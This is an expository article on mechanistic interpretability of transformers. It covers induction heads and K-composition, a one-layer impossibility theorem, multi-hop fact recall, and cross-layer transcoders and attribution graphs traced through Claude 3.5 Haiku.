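An attention head needs weights for where to read and weights for what to copy. At the current token, $i$, it multiplies the residual stream's vector by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query. At every token $j$ up to that point, it multiplies the vector by another matrix, $W_K$, to get a key. The score for reading from $j$ is the dot product of the two:

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) = x_i^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, x_j$$

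A function called softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives weights that add up to 1. If one token has a score of 10 and 99 others have a score of 0, the first gets more than 99% of the attention. The head then averages the tokens' vectors using these weights, multiplies the average by a matrix $W_{OV}$ and adds the result to the stream at $i$.

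In their 2021 work on transformer circuits, Elhage and colleagues studied small transformers with attention layers but no MLP layers. With only one layer, $x_j$ contains only token $j$ and its position. A head can therefore use just the current token and one earlier token to adjust the scores for the next one, and it does even this imprecisely. Suppose a head attends from "in" and "at" back to "keep", and copying from "keep" raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay". This makes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely, but also "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in real one-layer models.

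Such a model can also copy, by raising the score of a token it has already seen wherever that token would be plausible. But the key at "Dursley" has no information about the word before it, so the head can't look for the word that came after "Mrs".

### Two heads that continue a pattern

Take the string "A B … A", where the model should predict B. With two layers, it can do so as follows:

1. At every token, a head in the first layer attends to the token just before it and copies that token's identity. The stream at B now also contains "the previous token was A".
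2. At the last A, a head in the second layer forms a query from the current token. The keys come from the copied information, so the query matches the key at B.
3. The second head attends to B and copies it, which raises the score for B as the next token.

The algebra shows how the two heads combine. Let $e_j$ be the initial vector of token $j$, and let $P$ be the first head's copying matrix, its $W_{OV}$. After the first layer, the stream at $j$ is $x_j = e_j + P e_{j-1}$. Putting this into the second head's score, and leaving out what the first head adds on the query side, gives

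$$s_{ij} = e_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, e_j \;+\; e_i^T\, W_Q^T W_K P\, e_{j-1}$$

The first term compares the current token with token $j$, as in a one-layer model. The second compares it with the token *before* $j$, and its matrix $W_Q^T W_K P$ is a product of both heads' weights. If that matrix gives a large number whenever the two tokens are the same, the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because one head's output is used to compute another head's keys.

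They found this arrangement in a trained two-layer model, with one first-layer head feeding several heads in the second. They then showed the model a sequence of random tokens three times, so that knowledge of English couldn't help, and the second-layer heads still attended to the right places. They also checked the weights. A matrix that matches tokens with themselves, or copies them, should mostly have positive eigenvalues, which means it scales certain directions without reversing them. In every induction head, both the matching matrix and the copying matrix strongly fitted this prediction. They had picked these heads for their strong K-composition, which alone gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues.

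"Induction head" names a behaviour that different models can produce with different circuits. In GPT-2, Anthropic's researchers later saw signs that an earlier head copies the position of the previous A, and the later head then attends to the position after it.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tested whether first-layer heads contribute anything by themselves. In small models trained on a matching task, the researchers cut the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output but left the second layer's attention and copying intact. Accuracy fell from 99.99% to 99.98%. The first-layer heads had helped directly earlier in training, but by the end they contributed almost entirely through the second layer.

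### A sudden change during training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads account for most in-context learning in language models of any size. In-context learning here means predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it by comparing a model's average loss, or prediction error, at the 50th and 500th tokens. They followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

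In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (somewhat sooner in the small models). The gap in loss between positions 50 and 500 grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve. The ordinary one-layer model had no such transition.

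The models' predictions on the first paragraph of Harry Potter fit this account. After the transition, the models were much better at completing "The Dursleys", which repeats earlier text. They were worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appears, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two things happening at once could have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. They changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token:

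$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma k_j + (1-\sigma)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learned a number $\sigma$ between 0 and 1 during training. This gives a single layer the shifted key that normally requires two. One-layer models with this change went through the transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. Deleting individual heads from small trained models showed that, in those without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads.

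The evidence gets weaker in larger models, as their own ratings show:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" has no deletion experiments for its largest models and at most 15 snapshots of them over training. The paper also raises an alternative that its data could not exclude, that the transition may be when a network first learns to use one layer's output in another. Induction heads would then be one of several circuits that appear together, and a large model has room for many others.

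A few heads in the 13-billion-parameter model suggest that the mechanism can work on features as well as tokens. One head that copies repeated random text also attends to the corresponding next word when the same sentence appears in English, French and German. Another, given lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. If earlier layers represent months such as July and March partly along a shared direction, the head could match them using that direction. But these examples were hand-picked, and the researchers couldn't derive the behaviour from the weights.

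The transition to new behaviour occurs as a model of fixed size trains on more data, and it requires a second layer. Beyond two layers, parameter count made surprisingly little difference, and a tiny model and the 13-billion-parameter one both ended up near 0.4 nats. The larger models predict better at every position but gain most of that advantage in the first ten tokens.

The abruptness doesn't require anything complicated inside the network either. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a simplified setting in which 19 numbers can track the training of a two-layer model. Three of them make up the induction head, and their growth accounts for the drop in loss. When the researchers allowed only those three to change, the head emerged as before, or slightly faster.

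### What the one-layer theorem rules out

That one-layer models failed to learn induction in these experiments doesn't prove that they can't do it. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a limit. The task is to output, at each token, whatever followed the most recent earlier copy of that token, or a blank if there was no earlier copy. Suppose a one-layer transformer has $h$ heads, vectors of $m$ numbers and $p$ bits of precision. If it always solves the task on inputs of length $n$, then

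$$h\,m\,p \ge c\,n$$

for some constant $c$ above zero. A two-layer transformer needs only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, with precision that grows as the logarithm of $n$ (provided the vocabulary is no larger than $n$).

The proof splits the input between two people. Alice has a list of $k$ bits, and Bob has the position of the bit he needs. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing that position. Since Bob might need any of the bits, her message has to be at least $k$ bits long.

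They can turn this into an induction task. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob needs the third, they write each bit after a marker, with "?" in front of the one he needs and 0 in front of the others:

$$0\,1 \quad 0\,0 \quad ?\,1 \quad 0\,1 \quad ?$$

The correct output at the final "?" is the bit that followed the earlier "?", which is the bit Bob needs. In a one-layer transformer, each token's key and the information copied from it depend only on that token and its position, so Alice can compute her tokens' share of the attention average alone. For each head, she sends Bob $m$ numbers and a total weight, which takes roughly $hmp$ bits in total. Bob adds his own tokens' share and gets the answer. A one-layer transformer that solves the task therefore can't have $hmp$ much smaller than $k$, because a message that short couldn't convey Alice's $k$ bits.

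With two layers, the argument fails because the first layer can copy each token's predecessor into that token's vector, so the vectors at Alice's positions now depend on Bob's markers. She can no longer calculate her share without knowing which bit he needs.

The theorem therefore rules out any one-layer transformer of fixed size that solves the task exactly on inputs of every length. More training would not help, and neither would a more powerful MLP after the attention heads, because Sanford and colleagues already allow any function there. But the theorem doesn't rule out a large one-layer model that handles short inputs, or one that is usually right. Olsson's small models had 12 heads, 768 dimensions and a context of 8,192 tokens. At 16 bits of precision, $hmp$ is 147,456, far more than 8,192, so the theorem doesn't explain why the one-layer version failed to learn induction. That failure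 may depend more on what training can find. The theorem also doesn't cover the modified keys, because each depends on two tokens.

A harder version of the task does not always require more layers. An induction head can match on the last $k$ tokens instead of one, which helps when a single word has many possible continuations. Earlier work showed that three layers with one head each are enough for any $k$, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) gives a proof that two layers are enough.

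### Learning which parts are interchangeable

On tasks with more levels, extra layers reduce how much data a network needs. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues measured this in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023), using artificial data they call the Random Hierarchy Model.

The data come from nested rules. Suppose the class "portrait" can consist of "face, background" or "face, body". A face can in turn consist of "eyes, mouth" or "glasses, beard", and each of those parts can consist of any of several pairs of simpler shapes. The network receives only the simplest shapes and the class label. In the model, the features are arbitrary symbols and the rules are random. Each class or feature has $m$ interchangeable versions, which Cagnetta and colleagues call synonyms. Every version is a group of $s$ features from the level below, and no group is a version of more than one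 class or feature. With $L$ levels, an input therefore has $s^L$ symbols.

They counted how many training examples a network needs before its error on new inputs falls below a tenth of the error from guessing. For networks with more layers than the hierarchy has levels, the number was about

$$P^* \simeq n_c\, m^L$$

where $n_c$ is the number of classes. Take eight classes, eight synonyms, groups of two and three levels. Each input has eight symbols, and generating one involves seven choices among eight synonyms, so there are $8 \times 8^7$ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. A deep network needs about $8 \times 8^3 = 4{,}096$ of them. Shallow networks with two layers, which the researchers tested on a two-level hierarchy, needed a substantial fraction of all possible inputs.

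The formula follows from how a network can discover synonyms. Training examples with "eyes, mouth" in a certain place are split among the classes in the same proportions as those with "glasses, beard" there, apart from sampling error, because the class depends only on there being a face. Groups with different meanings usually have different proportions. If each level has $v$ features, the typical relative size of these differences is $\sqrt{mv/m^L}$. The relative sampling error with $P$ examples is about $\sqrt{n_c m v/P}$. Setting the two equal gives $P = n_c m^L$, since $v$ cancels. In the numerical case with $v = 8$, both are about 0.35 at 4,096 examples. With only 400 examples, the sampling error is more than three times the true difference.

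Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step during training, can use these shares without counting them explicitly. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a simplified network and showed that one step changes the weights for each group of symbols according to how often the group occurs with each class. Given enough data, synonyms therefore receive almost the same change, and the hidden layer responds to them in the same way.

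They looked for the same pattern in full deep networks by replacing groups of symbols with synonyms and measuring how much each layer's activations changed. Swapping the lowest-level synonyms made little difference from the second layer on, swapping synonyms one level up made little difference from the third layer on, and so on. All the levels became learnable at about the same training set size.

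This is coarse-graining inside a network. Once a layer responds to "eyes, mouth" and "glasses, beard" in the same way, later layers can use one variable, "face", instead of several combinations. But the researchers put that variable into the data, so this is what Krakauer and colleagues call knowledge-in.

Depth alone is also not enough to learn such rules. When the researchers arranged the rules so that no group of symbols helped predict the class by itself, deep networks' accuracy was close to chance even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. The researchers suggest that real images and language are learnable partly because their small parts are informative by themselves.

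### When the second step comes too late

Depth also sets the order of computation, because a layer can only use what earlier layers have computed. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied how language models recall two facts in a row. Completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" requires identifying John Lennon, the bridge between the two facts, and then Yoko Ono. The Dallas prompt has the same structure.

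They built 82,020 such queries and tested six models from the LLaMA and Pythia families, with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped any query that a model could still answer with part of it removed, for instance if the model completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". To learn what a vector represents, they inserted it into a separate prompt for a description and checked whether the model named John Lennon.

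In correctly answered queries, the bridge usually appeared in the early layers at the end of "Imagine", and the answer appeared later at the last word. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge first appeared around layer 8 on average, and the answer around layer 17. But the method detected the bridge in only 49% of that model's correct cases. The other answers may have come from a route that the method misses, or from one that doesn't use the bridge.

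The most informative failures were queries that a model got wrong even though it answered both single questions correctly. A conventional program could call the same lookup function twice, but a transformer runs each layer only once per token, and each layer has its own weights. If the bridge, Lennon, reaches the last word only after the layers that can retrieve his spouse, the model can't use that fact even though it has stored it.

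Biran and colleagues tested this by inserting a vector from a later layer at the same token in an earlier one, giving the model a second pass through the layers in between. For up to 66% of the failed queries, some choice of layers produced the correct answer. This is good evidence that these models contained the facts but lacked a late enough layer to combine them. However, the 66% figure includes every query that at least one choice of layers fixed, so it isn't the improvement one would get in practice. The direct evidence on timing is more mixed, because the bridge appeared later on average in failed queries than in successful ones in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two.

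Supplying intermediate results also helped in a later experiment on a different kind of composition. In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B to transform sentences in one or two steps, for instance by making a sentence passive and then turning it into a question. The model got most of the words right in two-step transformations, but rarely produced an exact match without the intermediate sentence. It also did poorly on new pairs of transformations, and did better when the researchers gave it the result of the first step. A written intermediate result enters the network again at layer one, so every layer is available for the second step. The model was fine-tuned on only about 500 examples of each two-step transformation, so the failures may partly reflect too little training.

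These failures make it harder to explain a model part by part. Someone who had checked only that the model could recall both facts would wrongly predict a correct answer. To predict correctly, they would also need to know which layers can retrieve each fact and when the bridge becomes available.

### Where composition happens

Several recent studies look for a region of the network that specialises in combining information. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, place it in the middle layers. They recorded how strongly each attention head in Qwen3-8B-Base responded while the model solved grade-school maths problems. For every pair of heads, they estimated how much information the two carried only jointly (synergy) and how much they shared. Heads with relatively more synergy were concentrated in the middle layers.

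They then tested whether the middle layers represent rules independently of particular words. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow the pattern ABBA. A probe trained to recognise such patterns in one vocabulary worked best on the other when it used the middle layers' output. The visible words themselves were harder to identify from the same layers.

As a causal test, they removed heads from Gemma3-12B-IT in order of their scores. Accuracy fell most when they started with the heads that scored highest for combining information, less when they removed heads at random, and least when they started with heads that mostly preserve information. This supports using the score to identify heads that matter for reasoning, but not necessarily the claim about composition. High-scoring heads are mostly in the middle layers, so removing them could do more damage because of where they are.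 The score also uses only the size of each head's output and ignores its direction, which is usually what distinguishes one feature from another.

Results differ in small models trained on artificial data. Liu (2025), in *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences from the Random Hierarchy Model and measured each layer's specialisation, meaning how much its attention varied with a token's place in the hierarchy. When a model predicted the next token, as most language models do, specialisation was strongest in the first two of its six layers. When a model filled in hidden tokens and could read in both directions, it was strongest in the last layer. In both cases, two of the middle layers scored close to zero. These scores measure attention patterns, not accuracy, although Liu treats similar scores as similar performance.

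These results need not conflict. A model can use artificial symbols directly, whereas a model of real text has to assemble words from fragments in its early layers and prepare its output in the late ones, which leaves much of the other work to the middle layers. But "the middle layers" is too coarse a location for a task such as two-step recall. In Biran's models, the bridge tended to form early, the answer became readable somewhat later, and the layers that most directly raised the answer's score were later still.

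### A new rule that the weights explain

The induction head is new in that neither head could continue a repeated pattern alone. Its parts also fully explain it, because the term that produces it contains the product $W_Q^T W_K P$, which anyone can calculate from the two heads' weights before running the model.

An added layer also makes the network easier to describe. Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models amount to enormous tables. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table of what a single head copies has around 2.5 billion entries. They saw no remaining mystery in how such a model works, but nobody could keep all of it in mind. The induction rule can be stated in one sentence and covers any two tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. It is coarse-grained because it depends on whether two tokens match, not which tokens they are. So an added layer can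 bring new organisation that researchers understand because they understand the parts.

So far, this complete kind of explanation covers only small models without MLP layers.

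## Tracing composed features through a large language model

Multiplying the weights of two attention heads explains an induction head, but the step from "Dallas" to "Texas" can run through MLP layers, where most neurons have several meanings. To trace such a step, researchers have to find the features in every layer and then work out which ones caused which. Training a sparse autoencoder on each layer and linking the resulting dictionaries gives a poor picture of composition, mainly because it counts the same feature many times.

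### One feature in many layers

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which two features are present in five successive layers. MLPs in the third and fourth layers combine them into a new feature, for instance with an AND, and all three features are present in the fifth. Separate autoencoders for each layer would find 13 features, because they would count each of the first two five times and the new one three times. Connecting them takes 14 arrows, ten of which only link a feature to itself one layer later. The computation itself involves three features and two arrows.

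This happens in real models too. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and traced its answer with a separate dictionary for each layer. They found a seven-step path on which every feature was about Copenhagen.

In many models, later layers have to repeat a feature in this way to keep it readable. What a layer writes into the residual stream stays there, but the stream's vector gets exponentially longer with depth, and each layer rescales the vector to a standard size before reading it. A feature that an early layer writes at strength 5 into a vector of length 10 is half as long as the whole vector. Once the vector's length reaches 100, the feature is only a twentieth as long.

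A feature can also be spread over several layers from the start, which is called cross-layer superposition. Two neighbouring MLP layers read almost the same residual stream, so they can work nearly in parallel, each computing part of the same feature. A researcher who looks at only one of the two layers finds only part of the feature.

### One dictionary for all the layers

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads and reconstructs several layers at once. If $a^l(x)$ is the vector of activations at layer $l$, the crosscoder computes one list of feature strengths for all the layers and rebuilds each layer from it:

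$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^{l}_{\mathrm{enc}}\, a^l(x) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^l(x) = W^{l}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f(x) + b^{l}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Training makes the following quantity small:

$$\sum_l \|a^l(x) - \hat{a}^l(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_l \|W^{l}_{\mathrm{dec},i}\|$$

The two terms serve the same purposes as in an ordinary autoencoder, but each feature has one strength shared by all the layers and a separate output direction for each layer. The crosscoder therefore treats a feature as the same in two layers if it is active on the same text in both, even if its direction differs between them.

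Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model. Most features were strongest in one layer and weakened on either side of it, often gradually, and many had substantial strength in most layers. Their directions changed a good deal from layer to layer, although much less than they would by chance, so searching for the same direction in every layer would miss many features at some layers. The gradual build-up is consistent with cross-layer superposition but doesn't prove it, since one layer might create a feature and later layers amplify it.

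With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders. In large training runs, it needed about twice as much computation as the autoencoders to reach the same loss. The researchers presented these results as preliminary. A crosscoder can also read from several models instead of several layers, or from snapshots of one model during training, as in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025).

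The basic crosscoder is not useful for tracing causes, because a feature's strength depends on every layer, including those after the layer where the model computed it. To say that one feature caused another, researchers need each feature to read from one place and write only to later places.

### Imitating the computation

Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a cross-layer transcoder. Where an autoencoder rebuilds its own input, a transcoder takes what goes into an MLP layer and predicts what comes out, so it imitates the layer's computation. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at its own layer and helps to predict the output of the MLP in that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature strengths are

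$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x^\ell)$$

where JumpReLU passes a number on unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise gives zero. The prediction for the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from every feature at that layer or earlier:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}^\ell$ and the true MLP output $y^\ell$, summed over the layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

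$$\sum_\ell \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec},i}\|\, a^\ell_i\big)$$

The function tanh levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds only slightly more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty therefore approximates the number of active features.

On the Copenhagen prompt, this collapsed the chain of city features into features at layer 1. In two graphs of one analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with transcoders each trained on a single layer.

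The largest transcoder for Anthropic's 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million, of which 235 were active. The average reconstruction error was 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku. The researchers estimate that training a transcoder with five million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model, would take about 3,800 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

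Putting the transcoder in place of the MLP layers gives a replacement model, which can be tested by checking whether it predicts the same next token as the original. For the 18-layer model, it did so on about 50% of prompts. This is a fairly hard test, because the researchers excluded trivial tokens by using only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Small errors in one layer alter the next layer's input, and they build up. Ameisen and colleagues report the 50% figure for the small model, so it doesn't measure how often a replacement for Haiku would agree with Haiku.

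### From a replacement model to a graph

Half is too low for explaining any particular answer, so the researchers build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model and record the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's prediction, then add that difference back as a fixed error term. They also record the attention weights between tokens and the factors by which the layers rescaled the stream, and hold these fixed. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original. The error terms guarantee this match however poor the features are, so it is not evidence that the features are right.

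What the fixing does provide is simple arithmetic. With attention frozen, information moves between tokens by multiplication and addition only, and the sole remaining nonlinearity is each feature's threshold. The effect of a source feature $s$ on the input of a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's strength on this prompt. The effective weight $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every route from the source's output directions to the direction the target reads, whether straight along the stream or through attention heads.

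For example, suppose a "Dallas" feature has strength 4 at the word "Dallas". A head at the last word gives half its attention to "Dallas", and what it copies from the feature has a dot product of 0.6 with the direction that a "Texas" feature reads. If this is the only route between the two features, the effective weight is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the edge is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. If "state" features add 0.5 and the error terms add 0.1, the "Texas" feature's input is 1.8, and the feature is active if this is above its threshold. Every feature's input is exactly the sum of contributions like these.

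An attribution graph has a node for each active feature at each token, for each input token, for each error term and for the likeliest outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune. They ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. In the example, "Dallas" supplies 1.2 of 1.8, or two thirds, of the input to "Texas". If "Texas" supplies 40% of the input to "Austin", this path from "Dallas" to "Austin" has a strength of 0.67 × 0.4, about 0.27. With the rescaled edges in a matrix $A$, the sum over paths of every length is

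$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500, but a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. How much to keep is a judgement, as the results for one prompt about an acronym show. In this table, completeness measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from sources other than error terms and pruned nodes.

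| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A person then groups features that play the same role on this prompt. None of the features in the "Texas" group for the Dallas prompt means simply "Texas". One is active on text about law and government in the state. Similarly, no feature was active on all 12 of the prompts the researchers wrote to make Haiku give the output word "during". The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

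### Testing the graph on the original model

The graph describes the replacement model, which might reach the same answer as the original through a different computation. The last step is therefore to change a group of features in the original model and observe the effect. To suppress a group, the researchers usually set it to a negative multiple of its normal strength, because setting it to zero often changes the output too little. They suspect this happens because a group captures only part of the mechanism.

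Part of this test is nearly circular. Suppose the graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising the score of a word. The edge from A to B is calculated from the two features' directions, so suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B when attention is frozen. The informative results are the effects on C and the word.

Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Ameisen and colleagues also perturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction, and the discrepancies compounded from layer to layer. This makes the graphs less reliable for long chains of composition than for single steps.

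### From Dallas to Austin

The full graph for the Dallas prompt adds detail to the chain from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". Features for the word "state" help activate the "Texas" group. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital city. Both groups raise the score of "Austin", directly and through a third group that specifically promotes "Austin". The shortcut is a direct edge from "Dallas" to the third group.

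Haiku normally gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. When Lindsey and colleagues (2025) suppressed the "Dallas" features, the most likely answers were Albany and Sacramento, at about a third each. The model still named a state capital, but for the wrong state. When they suppressed the group of features that promotes capitals, the most likely answer was "Texas". These results are consistent with two sub-features that have separate functions and whose effects combine near the output.

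The swap from Texas to California was one of five. In each, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, switched on the corresponding group from another prompt and left the text alone:

| Group in place of "Texas" | Prompt it came from | Answer | Probability | Strength of the new group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | Sacramento | 97% | 2× |
| Georgia | Savannah | Atlanta | 78% | 2× |
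| British Columbia | Vancouver | Victoria | 92% | 8× |
| China | Shanghai | Beijing | 66% | 8× |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | Constantinople | 93% | 8× |

The later part of the circuit evidently works for a range of places, since a stored link between "Dallas" and "Austin" would be unlikely to produce "Constantinople". But the places that aren't US states needed four times the strength, which suggests they fit the circuit less well.

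The swaps don't show how much of the original answer came through "Texas" and how much through the shortcut. The researchers set the "Texas" features to −2 times their normal strength, which does more than remove their contribution. The swap could therefore override a shortcut that mattered in the normal run.

### A rhyme before the line

The second case involves composition over a longer stretch of text. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Choosing the most likely token each time, the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model wrote most of the line without regard to the rhyme and chose a rhyming word only at the end, as a program that produces one token at a time could do.

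When researchers traced the word "rabbit" backwards, they found an important part of the graph at the line break, before the second line had begun. Features at "it" activated features for the sound of "it", which activated features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". Before "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, and at the end of the line they promoted the word "rabbit" itself. The researchers call this planning, in the sense that features for a possible last word affect the words that lead up to it.

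When the line had reached "starving", the model gave "rabbit" a probability of 81% and "habit" 19%. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the probability of "habit" rose to 95%. When they replaced the sound features with features for the sound "ee", the most likely word was "chimpanzee", at 42%. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features before the model wrote "like", the line had a different structure and ended in "a powerful habit".

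Suppressing both candidates and switching on a "green" feature from another poem at the line break made the model more likely to end the line with "green". Doing the same at other tokens had no effect.

This was one poem, so they also injected "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. One published example ends in "timid hare" after a "rabbit" injection, which suggests that the feature represents the word's meaning as well as the word itself. In the poems they examined without injections, they found features for a planned word only about half the time. Either the transcoder lacked features for the other words, or the model doesn't always plan. The interventions were also strong, at least ten times normal strength in the carrot poem. They show that these features can control the line, but are weaker evidence of how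 much the features usually control it.

One variable at the line break helps to predict several later words, including their grammar, which is relevant to the question of new organisation. The variable gives a small coarse-grained description of the line, but it leaves much of the line undetermined. In 500 unaltered samples of the whole second line, 34% ended in "habit", 34% in "it" and only 22% in "rabbit".

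### When the graph explains nothing

Both cases are among the roughly one quarter of prompts for which tracing gave a satisfying account. Among the rest, the most obvious failures involve the error terms. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward stops when it reaches one. In one example, Haiku refuses a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph's refusal features can't be traced back to the words that caused them. The transcoder probably reconstructs such text badly because so little of it appeared in the training data.

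The graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity is part of the explanation. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are on by default, and features for well-known people suppress them. Explaining why the model invents an answer requires explaining why these "can't answer" features were off. Researchers can add inactive features to the graph if they already suspect that those features matter. In this case, they found the relevant features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about a made-up "Michael Batkin".

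Freezing attention is probably the most serious limitation for studying composition. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out why the induction head attended to it, which is that "Aunt" came before it. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows the model copying the letter B from the correct option, but not how it picked that option. The researchers manually found three features that are active on correct answers and confirmed that they matter, but could only guess at the rest.

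### Tracing where attention goes

The formula for attention suggests a repair. If both vectors in a head's score, $x_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, x_j$, are sums of features, with strengths $a_m$ at $i$ and $b_n$ at $j$ and directions $d_m$ and $d_n$, the score is also a sum, apart from the errors:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n a_m\, b_n\; d_m^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, d_n$$

Each term belongs to a pair of features, one at each token. For "Aunt Sally", one would expect a large term pairing "this word is Aunt" at the end of the text with "the previous word was Aunt" at "Sally". This is the induction head's matching step, expressed in features. These terms would also capture interactions that a graph with frozen attention misses. For instance, when Haiku gives the opposite of "small", its antonym features seem to work partly by changing where heads attend.

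The number of terms makes this analysis difficult. With 235 active features at each token, a single head could have up to 55,225 feature pairs for one pair of tokens. Several heads may also perform one function together, in which case no head's list of pairs would make sense alone. The pairs also explain only a token's score, while the attention it gets depends on the scores of all the other tokens too, because softmax normalizes across them. Ameisen and colleagues suggest learning features for the attention layers themselves, or replacing those layers as the transcoder replaces the MLPs.

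### From one prompt to many

The weight of an edge in an attribution graph depends on how active the source feature is on that prompt, and often on that prompt's attention pattern as well. The graph for Dallas therefore doesn't show what will happen with Oakland. The dot product between what the source writes into the residual stream and what the target reads from it is the part of each connection that stays the same on every prompt. Researchers call it a virtual weight, and a full table of virtual weights would be much closer than an attribution graph to a wiring diagram of the whole network.

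But superposition spoils the table. With millions of directions in one stream, many pairs overlap by accident, so two features that are never active together can have a large virtual weight that never affects anything. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by multiplying the virtual weight $V_{st}$ by a measure of how often the two features occur together:

$$V_{st}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}$$

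More of the strongest connections make sense after this correction. But it also removes real connections in which one feature always switches the other off, since the two features are never active together, and it leaves out everything that goes through attention.

Limiting the problem to a narrow subject works better. The researchers studied all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, one path in Haiku estimates the answer at around 92, and another computes its last digit, 5. Together they give 95. The second path depends on a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

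There is a mathematical reason why the model needs such an intermediate feature. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a sum of a part that depends on the first number and a part that depends on the second. Write these as $g(x) + h(y)$. For any four numbers,

$$[g(1)+h(4)] + [g(2)+h(3)] = [g(1)+h(3)] + [g(2)+h(4)]$$

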